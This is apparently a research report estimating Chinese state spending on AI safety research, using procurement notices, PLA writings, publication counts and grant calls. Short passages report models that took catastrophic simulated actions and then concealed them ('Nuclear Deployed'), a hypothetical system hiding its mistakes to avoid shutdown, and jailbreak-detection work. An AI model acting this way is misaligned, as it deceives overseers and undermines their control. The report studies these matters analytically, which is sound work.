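Even a small share of this money would matter for an estimate of safety funding. If 1 percent of the $535.5 million paid for testing or robustness, that would be about 37 million yuan, more than three times the even-split estimate for all six of the NSFC's safety directions. The 1 percent is only an illustration, since the real share could be much higher or lower, and 767 of the notices list no value.

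Probasco and colleagues selected the requests in a similar way. A language model translated them into English, and the researchers read a large subset, checking the original Chinese. They found no requests for major weapons systems, and the PLA often wanted results within three to six months, which they take as a sign of experiments and prototypes.

Such short deadlines make public procurement a poor place to look for robustness research. A company with four months and a small budget can adapt and demonstrate an existing product, but it is unlikely to develop new ways to prove that a model is safe. By comparison, the science ministry allowed three to five years for its 2020 task on verifying AI systems.

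The PLA may also benefit from reliability work that companies did for civilian customers. In April 2026, CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reported that three years of procurement documents show the military adopting commercially available language models. If a company has trained its model to resist malicious prompts, the PLA benefits from that work without having funded it. The PLA would still need to test the model for its own purposes, and might want to remove some of the model's refusals.

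### Robustness in the requests

The requests that Probasco and colleagues describe are mainly for systems that support commanders' decisions, combine sensor data, watch people or protect networks. Only a few come close to research on AI's own failures.

The best match is a request for facial recognition with "anti-spoofing features", which stop someone from fooling the system with a false image. This belongs in category 3, attacks on AI. But the buyer wanted a working product with anti-spoofing as one feature, so it would be wrong to count the whole purchase as robustness research.

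Another request is for software to detect deepfakes, including four detection models and three benchmark datasets. The benchmarks could be useful to robustness researchers, but the software's purpose is to identify other people's fakes, which puts it in category 5. Requests for tools that counter radio jamming or detect network intruders also belong there. Some of these tools look for "backdoors" in computer networks, not in trained models. Probasco and colleagues describe no request whose main purpose is to keep an operator in control of an AI system.

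They didn't count requests by technique or task, because many are too vague and others involve several techniques, so the percentage that concerned robustness can't be calculated. They also left most requests about robots, autonomous vehicles and training for later papers. Tests of AI behavior may be more common in those requests, since a vehicle that moves by itself needs more testing than a program that translates documents.

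### Why commanders want reliable AI

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discuss obstacles to using it. Authors from the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defense industry wrote 16. Many doubt that current AI would work reliably against an enemy, because a model may fail when conditions differ from its training data, and an opponent can contaminate that data or alter the inputs. Officers also have little basis for deciding whether to follow a recommendation that nobody can explain.

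Some problems are worse for China than for the United States. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data, and several authors think exercises are too unlike real fighting to fill the gap. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complain that some military data exists only on paper.

According to the articles, testing is essential but very hard to do well. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and there are few agreed standards. Proposals include standard datasets, dedicated test sites, and testing each component separately before adding it to a larger system. Research on these proposals would fit category 2 (errors and opacity), or category 3 where the tester plays an attacker. The articles are good evidence of demand for this research, but they don't show that anyone agreed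 to fund it.

The motive is largely practical. Soldiers may ignore a system they don't trust, and a system that misjudges a situation could harm civilians or friendly forces, or start a wider conflict. Concern about escalation is probably overrepresented in this sample, because six of Bresnick's seven search terms paired AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability.

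More recent evidence comes from PLA Daily, the Central Military Commission's newspaper. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed more than 370 of its articles and found that they acknowledge malfunctions, biased data and manipulation by opponents. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 by keyword. The number linking AI to data quality or management rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and there were 71 in the first half of 2026. Some articles warn of models with "high score, low ability", which do well in evaluations but badly in use.

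Lim identifies several data problems, including one that better models would not solve. If officers who fear a purge exaggerate their units' readiness, a decision-support system that relies on their reports will repeat the exaggeration. Systems that rely on sensors are less exposed. Lim found no article connecting political pressure on officers with bad data for AI among roughly 57,000 on AI, command or party control. Even a well-funded research program on robustness could therefore avoid this subject.

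Researchers disagree about how much PLA leaders expect AI to do. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision-support systems partly to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. That would make reliability more important, since a weak officer is less likely to notice a bad recommendation. Lim finds almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders' judgment with AI. The number of articles that explicitly reserve the final decision or responsibility for a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, or from 4.7 to 6.1 percent of the newspaper's AI coverage. PLA Daily publishes nothing without official approval, so its articles are good evidence of the PLA's declared position but much weaker evidence of what it will do in a war.

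Some of the PLA's responses to unreliable AI don't involve AI research. Defense One (2025) reports that in April PLA Daily warned commanders against depending on the technology and amplifying its biases. The proposed remedy was to train commanders to judge when to overrule it, partly through simulations that include deception. The cost would fall under military training, so a search for AI safety grants would not find it.

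### Reliability is not the same as control

An AI system that plans an army's supplies is unreliable if it fails in wartime because its data came from peacetime. Better data might fix this problem. It would do little to stop a system from hiding its mistakes so that its operators keep it running, which is an example of what alignment researchers mean by loss of control.

The military authors write mostly about unreliable systems. One article Bresnick cites warns that people may be unable to control AI fully and that this could endanger society. But elsewhere in his sample, concerns about control are tied to escalation, which an ordinary malfunction could also cause. PLA Daily insists on human authority, but according to Lim, its main argument is that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Giving commanders the final decision is useful, but it doesn't provide a technical means of stopping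 a system that evades instructions.

Some research would serve both military and alignment purposes, such as methods for explaining a model's decisions, detecting abnormal behavior, or making an override work when communications fail. A military funder with no interest in alignment could therefore pay for results that alignment researchers want. The same results could also make weapons more effective, which is a good reason to report military funding separately even when the research fits category 2 or 3.

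State security officials have used language that sounds closer to alignment. In April 2025 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for stronger assessment and prevention of risks so that technologies are "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". Concordia AI thinks the phrase suggests concern about loss of control. That is possible, but the phrase is a stock slogan. In the same passage Chen also complains that advanced countries block others from catching up, so "controllable" may again mean independence from foreign suppliers.

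Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued much more clearly in a February 2025 essay that existential risks from AI belong on the national security agenda. He later told an audience at Alibaba that these risks matter more than national or military security. If the security agencies adopted his view, they would have a reason to fund category 1 research. Neither Lu's essay nor Chen's, in Concordia AI's account, announces any money for it.

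### What missing records can prove

The public record omits more than classified notices. The PLA posts requests publicly partly to reach companies outside the traditional defense industry, so the record is weighted toward what those companies sell. A military academy that tests AI with its own staff doesn't need to issue a tender, so its testing may not appear. McFaul and colleagues add that winning a public contract may give a company access to contracts that are never advertised. A small public purchase of testing software could therefore be a one-off or the start of a larger secret project.

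Checking the public notices is also difficult. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and the study doesn't cite individual documents because of their sensitivity. Jamestown, an American think tank, reviewed six months of military tenders, but Reuters could not verify all of them, and the defense ministry did not answer its request for comment. Even a complete document can be unclear. In some of the shorter requests, "algorithm" could mean machine learning or ordinary mathematics.

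It is hard to tell from a recipient's name who funded the research or for what purpose. Civilian universities win PLA contracts, and researchers at military universities can hold civilian grants. An NSFC grant to a military university counts as NSFC funding, not military funding. The AI megaproject's stated interest in national defense makes civilian and military funding even harder to separate.

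The public record would probably look much the same whether the PLA had a large robustness program or none. Suppose an analyst thinks the two are equally likely before looking. If there is no program, public notices will certainly not show one. If there is a large one, secrecy and in-house work might still keep it out of sight nine times in ten. After finding nothing, the analyst should lower the probability of a large program from 50 percent to

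0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47 percent.

The search has barely changed the probability. If large programs left public traces half the time, the same result would lower it to 33 percent, so the conclusion depends on how well the PLA hides such work. Nobody outside the PLA knows how well it does, but the detail in some of its public requests suggests that it doesn't hide everything.

The military articles show that people on the PLA's payroll study why AI fails and how to test it, so spending on the subject is above zero. There is no comparable evidence for an upper limit, and none of these sources shows military funding for research on models that pursue their own goals. An estimate based on civilian records should therefore list military funding as unknown rather than zero.

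CSET has published the raw contract data behind its 2020 study, which might help narrow the gap a little. Someone could search the data for contracts on testing, adversarial attacks and verification, and add up the values where they are given. This would give a minimum figure for one year, though the data is old.

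## What grant acknowledgments and publication counts show

Scientific papers show much more about what Chinese safety researchers study than about who funds the work. On a broad definition, authors at Chinese institutions contributed to about 12 percent of the world's English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024. On a narrow definition, limited mostly to large models, they released about 18 papers a month in 2024. Many papers name their grants, but no published study seems to break down either set by funder.

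### How to count funders

Finding out which Chinese programs support alignment papers and which support papers on attacks takes six steps, and each step can change the answer.

1. Choose the papers. A keyword search is fast but crude. As with grant titles, "alignment" brings in unrelated papers, and leaving the word out loses much of the field.
2. Decide which papers are Chinese. The usual rule goes by the institution an author lists, not by citizenship. A Chinese citizen at Stanford counts for the United States, and a team at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing counts for China, though an American company employs it.
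3. Copy out the funders and grant numbers. Authors may put them in a footnote or just before the references, or leave them out.
4. Merge different names for the same funder. "NSFC" and the foundation's full Chinese name are easy to match. "National Science Foundation" is harder, because it could be the American agency or a careless translation.
5. Assign topics. A paper that uses a model's internal signals to block malicious prompts could go under interpretability or attacks.
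6. Count. If a paper names three funders, whole counting credits each with one paper and fractional counting credits each with a third of a paper. Whole counting favors funders whose grants usually appear alongside others.

Papers without a funding line create the most uncertainty. Suppose 60 of 100 papers name a funder and 45 of those name the NSFC. The NSFC then supported 75 percent of the papers that name a funder, but its share of all 100 could be anywhere from 45 to 85 percent, depending on how many of the other 40 it funded. Readers can't work out this range if a study reports only the 75 percent.

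Names can also cause counting errors. The AI megaproject changed its title between 2022 and 2026, so a careless count would treat it as two programs. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory are different bodies, but software that matches similar names might combine them.

Shared names also make it hard to link papers to grant records by project leader. Liu, Shi and Zhang had to separate researchers with the same name before they could analyze 40 years of NSFC grants for a 2026 working paper, according to *A Handful of Elite Universities Have Dominated China's Basic Science Funding*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research center. Their paper covers all of the NSFC's fields, so it doesn't give a figure for AI safety.

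### Counting by citation links

CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) was an early attempt to map the field. Toner and Acharya started with groups of papers connected by citations and kept the 42 in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5 percent contained a safety keyword. They then read titles and abstracts and dropped groups that were mostly about something else, including any in which less than 40 percent of a random sample looked relevant.

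The remaining eight groups contained 15,197 papers. Three groups were about robustness, two about interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and three about reward learning, in which a system infers its goal from people rather than having it specified directly. The United States led in all three fields. Chinese robustness research grew quickly between 2018 and 2020, but China was far behind in interpretability, where the European Union was a close second. China had risen to third in reward learning.

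The robustness result fits the funding calls of those years, since the science ministry's 2020 verification task and 2021 privacy task both covered attacks. But the calls may not have caused the growth, because adversarial examples were a fashionable subject worldwide and Chinese researchers would probably have worked on them anyway.

The reward learning result is even weaker evidence about alignment. Much of that research aimed to make robots copy or respond to individual people, and Toner and Acharya thought it an awkward fit for "AI safety". They also give two estimates of the share of relevant papers in the group that includes learning from human feedback. The share is 81 percent in the main text and 56 percent in the appendix, a difference of about 340 papers. That gap is too large for the stated margin of 10 points either way to explain, so one of the figures is presumably a mistake.

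### The broad count

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) now publishes regular figures on AI safety research, which it identifies with a classifier. ETO defines this research as work that helps AI systems do their intended jobs in real conditions with few harmful side effects. Its *How we define AI safety* includes robustness, explainability, alignment, bias, monitoring and testing. CSET staff labeled sample articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules that predicted those labels, kept the rules that were right at least 74 percent of the time, and used them to train the classifier.

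ETO's definition overlaps only partly with the five categories used for grants. It leaves out AI for policing or cyber defense, which matches the treatment of category 5. But it also leaves out most research on training models without exposing private data, so many papers from the megaproject's 2021 privacy task would not count. Research on content control might count, because ETO infers developers' intentions partly from what is legal, and a paper on keeping a Chinese chatbot within the content rules could qualify on that basis.

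ETO has published three sets of figures, first in *The state of global AI safety research*, then in *Still a drop in the bucket* and most recently on its *AI safety* page. "Top-cited" means the most-cited 10% of each year's articles.

| Years covered | Articles worldwide | US share | Chinese share | US share of top-cited | Chinese share of top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
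| 2018 to 2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019 to 2024 | About 56,000 (implied) | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

I wouldn't trust the table's apparent sharp fall in the American share while China's holds steady. The shares imply about 13,500 American articles in the 2018 to 2023 edition, and the latest edition has 11,829. The latest edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, and ETO reports that annual American output grew 66 percent between 2019 and 2024, so the count should have risen. The underlying records or the classification must have changed between editions.

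Missing affiliations are probably part of the explanation. In the latest edition, the ten leading countries account for at most 57 percent of all articles. Japan is tenth with 931, so it would take at least 26 more countries with as many articles as Japan to supply the rest. More plausibly, a large share of the articles have no recorded country. If a third lacked one, China's 6,772 articles would be 18 percent of those with a known country, compared with 12 percent of all articles.

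ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to get. This restriction lowers China's figure further, and ETO's *Documentation* for these figures advises against drawing firm conclusions about China's total output. The effect on technical safety research may be modest, since Toner and Acharya repeated some searches with Chinese keywords, using data that then included a large Chinese database, and found no additional groups of papers. However, much Chinese scholarship on AI law and ideology appears only in Chinese, and ETO's definition would exclude a good deal of it anyway.

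Comparisons within the latest edition are safer than comparisons between editions. Chinese output grew 365 percent between 2019 and 2024, more than five times the American rate. About 13.5 percent of Chinese articles were top-cited, against 13.9 percent of American ones, so the extra volume doesn't seem to consist mainly of papers that nobody reads. (Citations are a poor measure of whether research makes AI safer, of course.)

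A few institutions account for much of the Chinese total. Tsinghua University contributed to 588 articles and the Chinese Academy of Sciences to 494. Tsinghua had 145 top-cited articles, the most of any organization in the world. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu together contributed to at most 363, or about 5 percent of Chinese articles. Universities and state institutes therefore probably produce most of this research, although smaller companies don't appear in the ranking.

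### The narrow count

Concordia AI counts far fewer papers because its database covers only research on frontier AI, which includes large general-purpose models and models for scientific research. *The State of AI Safety in China* explains that this excludes many safety-relevant papers on smaller models. Papers must also have a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. The database includes research on attacks that make a model misbehave, but not research on protecting data and model parameters from theft.

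On this definition, Chinese institutions released about 6 papers a month from April to October 2023, nearly 15 a month over the next six months, and an average of 18 a month in 2024. Concordia AI thinks the steady rate during 2024 might mean interest had leveled off. These figures predate the new edition of its report, released in July 2026. *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, an October 2026 ChinaTalk article, describes technical safety research in China as still growing.

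Concordia AI also counts "key research groups". It looks at the last two or three authors on each paper, who usually guided the work, and includes a group if one such author appears on at least three papers. The count fell from 13 in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024 because Concordia AI had tightened its criteria, even though researchers were publishing much more. The count then rose to 24 by December.

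Concordia AI suggests that more researchers may be making frontier safety their main focus, but some of the new groups may have qualified simply because they had more time to publish. The database covered about 13 months in May and 20 months in December. If the threshold of three papers applied to the whole period, a group publishing one paper every six months would have qualified in December but probably not in May.

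Five of the 24 groups were in private companies, up from two in May. Companies are more prominent among the leading groups than ETO's figures suggest they are in the field as a whole, perhaps because frontier research needs large models, which companies have.

### Do definitions explain the gap?

ETO's Chinese total averages 94 articles a month over six years, more than five times Concordia AI's figure for 2024. The gap for 2024 must be larger, because Chinese output in ETO's data was growing fast, so its last year would be well above the average.

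Most of the difference between ETO's and Concordia AI's counts comes from their definitions. ETO includes papers on bias in credit scoring and on explaining medical image classifiers, while Concordia AI does not. ETO also requires only one author at a Chinese institution, while Concordia AI requires a substantial contribution. These rules all make ETO's count higher, and there is no reason to think either organization has badly miscounted.

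Definitions and dates also help explain why the studies emphasize different topics. Toner and Acharya identified robustness as the field where Chinese research was growing substantially, and adversarial examples dominated that field worldwide. Concordia AI found in 2024 that alignment was the most common subject, followed by a strong body of work on robustness. Toner and Acharya's data ends around 2020, when few people trained large language models to follow human preferences. Concordia AI's data begins after ChatGPT had made that training standard. Concordia AI also counts such training as alignment, so a paper on making a chatbot more polite and harmless could be included even if it doesn't consider loss of control.

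The studies' findings on interpretability are consistent. China was behind in the older data, and Concordia AI still found little Chinese interpretability research in 2024, though its share was growing. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* lists papers on the inner mechanisms of models, agent security and AI for science among the technical work it covered in 2026.

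Similar totals can also be misleading. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* reports 29,858 articles on "trustworthy AI" over five years, almost the same as the number of AI safety articles in ETO's first edition. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* lists the 13 search terms behind that figure, which come from an American risk framework and include privacy, a topic ETO's safety definition mostly leaves out. The two sets of articles overlap, but their similar size is a coincidence.

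### Seven papers from early 2025

A small sample shows how much the results depend on the last steps of the method. It consists of all seven technical papers that *AI Safety in China #19* highlighted for January to March 2025. Concordia AI chose them because they were noteworthy, so they are probably more original and more focused on advanced AI than the average Chinese safety paper.

| Paper | Institutions | Main category | Secondary |
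|---|---|---|---|
| *The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs* | Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 1 | None |
| *Nuclear Deployed* | Tsinghua University, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | 1 | None |
| *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI* | Chinese Academy of Sciences, Xiaohongshu | 1 | None |
| *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Alibaba | 1 | None |
| *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* | City University of Hong Kong, Harbin Institute of Technology, Microsoft | 2 | 3 |
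| *X-Boundary* | Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Shanghai AI Laboratory | 3 | 2 |
| *Spot Risks Before Speaking!* | Xi'an Jiaotong University | 3 | 2 |

Two of the alignment papers address how to supervise a model more capable than its supervisors, a problem the main state calls hardly mention. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI* describes recursive self-critiquing, in which people judge a critique of an answer, or a critique of that critique, because this is often easier than judging the answer itself. Current models were bad at critiquing themselves this way. The Alibaba researchers used debates between two strong models to help a weaker one supervise better.

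*Nuclear Deployed* clearly belongs in category 1 because it tests for deception. It ran 14,400 simulated decisions with 12 leading models and found that many chose catastrophic actions on their own and then tried to cover them up. *The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs* is harder to classify. It trained a model to tell legitimate requests about chemical synthesis from harmful ones, and someone who sees every harmful request as an attack would put it in category 3.

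*Spot Risks Before Speaking!* is the hardest paper to code. The researchers found parts of a model that respond to unsafe prompts, then used them to build a detector that cut successful attacks from 80 percent to under 5 percent. The result is a defense, so its primary category is 3. A coder who gave more weight to the discovery would put it in category 2, which would double the number of papers in category 2 and halve the number in category 3.

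None of the seven papers is mainly about political content, which reflects Concordia AI's interests more than the makeup of Chinese research. A list of frontier safety papers is therefore a poor basis for estimating how state money is divided between alignment and content control.

The newsletter lists the papers' institutions but not their funders, and any estimate of state funding based on institutions alone depends on how the papers are counted. Six of the seven papers, or 86 percent, have at least one mainland public institution. If each paper is divided equally among its institutions, the public share falls to 62 percent. Only three papers, or 43 percent, come entirely from mainland public institutions.

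For the four alignment papers, the figures are 75, 50 and 25 percent. All these figures measure who employs the authors, not who paid for the research. A university pays a professor's salary, but a company might have supplied the computing, and Hong Kong universities have their own public funders. The sample is also far too small to generalize from. Even in a random sample of 12 papers, a true share of 50 percent could easily show up as 25 or 75 percent.

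### Following a grant number

Funding lines provide a firmer link, and the grant number sometimes identifies the program even if the authors get its name wrong. Recent NSFC grants in information science have numbers beginning with 62, and older ones with 61. The prefix identifies the department, but the subject has to come from the project's title or abstract, which the NSFC's public records often include along with the leader, dates and amount.

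Three of the social science papers discussed earlier show what a reader can learn from a grant number. Grant 21ZDA113 supported Sun Chengyu and Wang Yonggui's paper on AI and ideological security. The letters ZD are short for *zhongda* (重大), "major", and refer to the major projects of the National Social Science Fund. The grant was for the project on a party plenum, and the program that funded it is not specifically for AI.

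The other two papers, by Sun Kaiqi and Sun Xilong, cite education ministry grants 24YJC710065 and 20YJA710031. Both numbers have 710 in the middle, which seems to be a field code. If so, Sun Xilong's grant, whose subject is not stated, was probably in the same field as Sun Kaiqi's study of students' online culture.

A count of papers by funder would show one AI paper for the social science fund and two for the education ministry, but at least two of the grants were for other subjects.

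Technical papers should be easier to trace in one respect, because the NSFC's calls on generative AI and data science were at least about AI. A safety paper that cites a grant from one of these calls could be linked to it. Most grant numbers will probably lead to ordinary grants, where the applicant chose the subject.

### Why papers don't add up to a budget

One grant usually supports several papers. Suppose a four-year grant leads to ten papers, three of them about safety. A count of papers would credit the funder with three safety papers, while a count of grants would treat the whole project as safety research. Neither count shows how much of the team's effort went into the safety papers, which might have been quick side projects or taken up most of the four years.

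Papers also cite several grants without explaining what each one paid for. One might have covered a student's stipend and another conference travel. The order of the grants doesn't reliably show how much each contributed, because some funders reward teams for listing them first.

General grants are probably the largest source of error in this field. According to SCCEI, the NSFC awards roughly $4.5 billion a year, and researchers need a grant to get tenure, so most established academics who publish on safety will have held one, whatever it was for. The NSFC's name could appear on a large share of Chinese safety papers even if the agency had never issued a call for proposals on the subject. That would still be state support in the sense that the money helped pay for the work, but it wouldn't show that anyone at the NSFC had decided to fund safety.

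Some of the funding never appears in acknowledgments. Machine learning conferences usually review papers anonymously, so authors remove their acknowledgments before submitting, and many post a similar version online as a preprint. Preprints make up much of the recent literature, so the newest papers have the least funding information. Checking the published versions, which come out months later, would recover some of it.

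Acknowledgments also omit salaries. An Alibaba researcher has no reason to acknowledge a salary, so the company's name in the author list is the only sign of its contribution. Staff at a state laboratory with its own operating money can also publish without citing a grant. Acknowledgments therefore overstate the importance of competitive grants and understate laboratory spending. This matters for China because the laboratories that test frontier models could account for some of the largest public spending on safety.

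Private donations probably leave a much smaller gap. ChinaTalk describes independent Chinese AI safety work as having almost no money, and blames the rules on charities more than a lack of rich people. A list of Chinese safety funders would be shorter than a British or American one, which would include several foundations. It would also be made up mostly of state bodies, even if the state spent little.

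Chinese papers can also acknowledge funding from foreign governments. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) announced an investigation of two state-backed laboratories that had written roughly 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. It says the papers repeatedly acknowledged American and British government funding. The foundation is an advocacy group and was interested in surveillance, not safety, but joint papers on safety will have the same mixture of funders, so it would be wrong to attribute all of their cost to China.

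Publication counts also lag behind funding. A 2025 paper may result from a 2021 grant, and the NSFC's data science and AI projects run until the end of 2026, so many of their papers have yet to appear. Military and commercial research may never be published.

A useful funder count is still feasible. Concordia AI's database has roughly 200 papers for 2024, few enough for two people to read every funding line and note which papers have none. For the broader field, ETO's *Documentation* for its OpenAlex add-on describes how to apply the same safety classifier to OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. A random sample of 400 Chinese safety papers from OpenAlex would estimate the share that names a given program to within about 5 percentage points, before allowing for coding errors and missing acknowledgments.

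## Estimating the total

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what the Chinese state spends on AI safety research. The funding calls and grant programs described so far imply roughly 30 to 130 million yuan a year under a broad definition that includes alignment, robustness, security and content control. For alignment and control alone, they imply 1 to 11 million yuan. Estimates that start from China's total public spending on AI research are higher and have much wider ranges. All these figures exclude military spending and are reliable only as orders of magnitude.

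### Published judgments

Concordia AI's judgment that the state had made no major investment in safety research is still the best known. It covered NSFC grants as well as government plans and pilots. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), which reported the judgment, gives no sum and does not define "major". The article appeared ten months before the NSFC's 35 million yuan call on data science and AI, but more than three years after the science ministry's call for work on verifying AI systems. Concordia AI presumably thought the verification work was too small to count, or too far from the most advanced models.

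Fu Jie, a visiting scholar in Hong Kong who works on interpretability, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30 percent of his time on safety, partly because he could not find enough funding, especially from industry. He is only one researcher, but his case illustrates why the total is hard to estimate. Other grants and employers pay for some of the time spent on safety research.

ChinaTalk's remark about the lack of money for independent safety work concerns organizations outside the state system, so state laboratories could still be spending substantial amounts. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It also notes the lack of targeted funding figures. Output seems to have grown, though two single months are weak evidence of a trend.

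### Public spending on AI research as a whole

Estimates of China's overall AI spending once varied widely. A speaker at a US Air Force event predicted at least $70 billion by 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a 2019 CSET paper by Acharya and Arnold, gave a much lower figure for public research.

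Acharya and Arnold started from the finance ministry's total for government science and technology spending in 2018, 832.7 billion yuan. The ministry had labeled 436.7 billion of this as basic research, applied research or development. They then estimated how much of that concerned AI. For basic research they used NSFC grants, of which 1 to 3 percent by value were about AI. For the rest they examined 40 calls from the National Key Research and Development Program. Using a strict keyword rule, they classed 22 of the 594 sub-projects as AI research. With a generous rule they classed 85, many of them about robots or "smart" infrastructure. After allowing for budgets and rounding, they settled on 3 to 10 percent.

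Acharya and Arnold estimated that China's civilian public spending on AI research in 2018 was 11.7 to 39 billion yuan. They had low to moderate confidence in this range, but were more confident that the true figure was not tens of billions of dollars. They thought the state could have spent at most 19 billion yuan on military AI research, and only if all its undisclosed science spending was military, which they considered highly unlikely.

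No later estimate of this kind has been found, but growth in the science budget allows a rough update. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) puts the 2025 science and technology budget at 1.24 trillion yuan, 49 percent more than in 2018. If AI's share stayed the same, public spending on AI research would have been 17 to 58 billion yuan in 2025. AI's share has probably risen since ChatGPT's release, so this range may be too low. CGTN (2026) reports that China spent 3.93 trillion yuan on research and development in 2025, but that figure includes company spending, so it is unsuitable for this estimate.

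Dollar figures here use a rate of about 6.8 yuan to the dollar, which is implied by Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). At that rate, the updated range is $2.6 billion to $8.6 billion.

### Adding up the calls

The simplest method is to divide the total in a megaproject guide by the number of tasks it lists. In 2022 the Ministry of Science and Technology planned to spend 472 million yuan on 16 tasks. Setting aside the 40 million for young scientists leaves 432 million for the other 15, or 28.8 million each if split evenly. The task on AI legislation would then get 6 percent of the total.

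That is almost certainly too much. Three of the 15 tasks could support up to 21 projects between them, while the other 12 would normally support one each. If the ministry filled all those places, there would be 33 projects averaging 13.1 million yuan, and the legislation project would get less than 3 percent. Legal research also costs less than making chips or testing software in a steelworks, as other teams in the call had to do. Even 5 million yuan, about 1 percent of the call, would be more than six times a normal major grant from the National Social Science Fund.

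For 2021, the same calculation divides 534 million yuan evenly among 21 tasks, which gives the data security and privacy task 25.4 million, or just under 5 percent. The Ministry of Science and Technology allowed up to 24 projects across eight of the tasks, so there could be as many as 37 projects in total, with an average of 14.4 million each. The 25.4 million estimate is easier to defend than the higher figure for the legal task was, because this task needs engineers and a trial on a million devices. For the 2020 call, dividing 560 million yuan evenly among 22 tasks gives the verification task 25.5 million.

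Most of these projects last three to five years, so dividing by four gives a yearly cost. The table counts all the known grants as running at once in a typical year of the mid-2020s. This somewhat overstates the total, because the 2020 projects may have ended before the newest ones began.

The NSFC's thematic calls are small. Assuming an even split of funding, their six safety directions total an estimated 11.6 million yuan, or about 6 million a year.

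Ordinary NSFC grants are harder to estimate because applicants choose the subjects, so the calculation uses a number of grants and an average size. Acharya and Arnold found 1,268 AI-related NSFC grants from 2018, worth $118 million, or about 640,000 yuan each. (They ask readers not to cite their component figures alone, and this one is used only as a typical grant size.) According to Yicai's *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026), the NSFC will fund almost 70,000 projects this year. If 3 percent were about AI, there would be 2,100 new AI grants a year, and 8,400 active at any time if each lasted four years. If 2 percent of those were about safety, there would be 168 safety grants, costing 27 million yuan a year. The low and high cases use 1 and 5 percent.

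| Source, broad definition | Low | Middle | High | What changes between cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI megaproject | 8 | 16 | 26 | Cost per task, and whether shared driving counts |
| Cybersecurity programs | 5 | 11 | 18 | Cost per task, and two newer tasks with no published sums |
| NSFC thematic calls | 3 | 6 | 12 | Half or double the even split |
| Ordinary NSFC grants | 13 | 27 | 67 | Safety share of 1, 2 or 5 percent |
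| Shanghai and Beijing | 1 | 6 | 10 | Number of planned projects that get money |
| **Total, million yuan a year** | **30** | **66** | **133** | |

In the middle case, the cybersecurity row covers three tasks from the 2022 program, including the one on recommendation algorithms, at the program's average of 14 million yuan each. The social science topic on value alignment would add less than half a million yuan a year.

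The total is much smaller under the narrow definition, which covers only alignment and control. None of the ministry or city tasks has alignment as its main subject, so only NSFC money remains. The two thematic directions that mention alignment account for about 2 million yuan a year in the middle case. If 5 percent of the ordinary safety grants concern alignment or control, they add 1.3 million, bringing the total to about 3 million yuan (half a million dollars) a year. The total is about 1 million yuan in the low case, which uses 2.5 percent for the ordinary grants, and about 11 million in the high case, which uses 10 percent.

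The narrow figure of 3 million yuan looks too low to explain the amount of research. Concordia AI counted an average of 18 frontier safety papers a month in 2024, or 216 for the year. If half were about alignment, the narrow figure would be about 30,000 yuan per paper, which would hardly pay for a student. Much of the money must therefore come from companies, university salaries, grants for other subjects and laboratory budgets.

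Laboratories are the largest omission. Suppose a safety researcher costs a state laboratory 600,000 yuan a year, including equipment and overheads. Twenty researchers working on alignment would cost 12 million yuan, more than the high case for all narrow grants combined. A hundred working on safety in the broad sense would cost 60 million, which would nearly double the middle case.

### Working down from public AI spending

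A calculation from the top includes laboratories automatically, at the price of cruder assumptions. It multiplies three numbers:

safety spending = public AI research spending × safety share of papers × relative cost of safety research.

The updated CSET range supplies the first number, with 32 billion yuan as the middle value.

ETO's data has 6,772 Chinese AI safety articles for 2019 to 2024, with 365 percent more in the last year than in the first. If output grew at a steady rate, about 2,100 of these were published in 2024. The safety share of Chinese AI papers that year would then be about 2 percent if Chinese institutions published 100,000 AI papers, 1 percent if they published 200,000, and 5 percent if they published 40,000. The total number of AI papers depends heavily on whether it includes those that merely use machine learning in medicine or engineering.

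The last number is needed because papers cost very different amounts. Public AI spending pays for robots, chips and industrial trials, while many safety papers test an existing model, which costs less. The middle case assumes that safety's share of papers is twice its share of funding. The low case assumes it is four times as large, and the high case assumes the two shares are equal.

| Definition and case | AI research spending | Safety share | Relative cost | Alignment share | Result |
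|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, low | 17.4 billion yuan | 1% | 0.25 | All | 44 million yuan |
| Broad, middle | 32 billion | 2% | 0.5 | All | 320 million |
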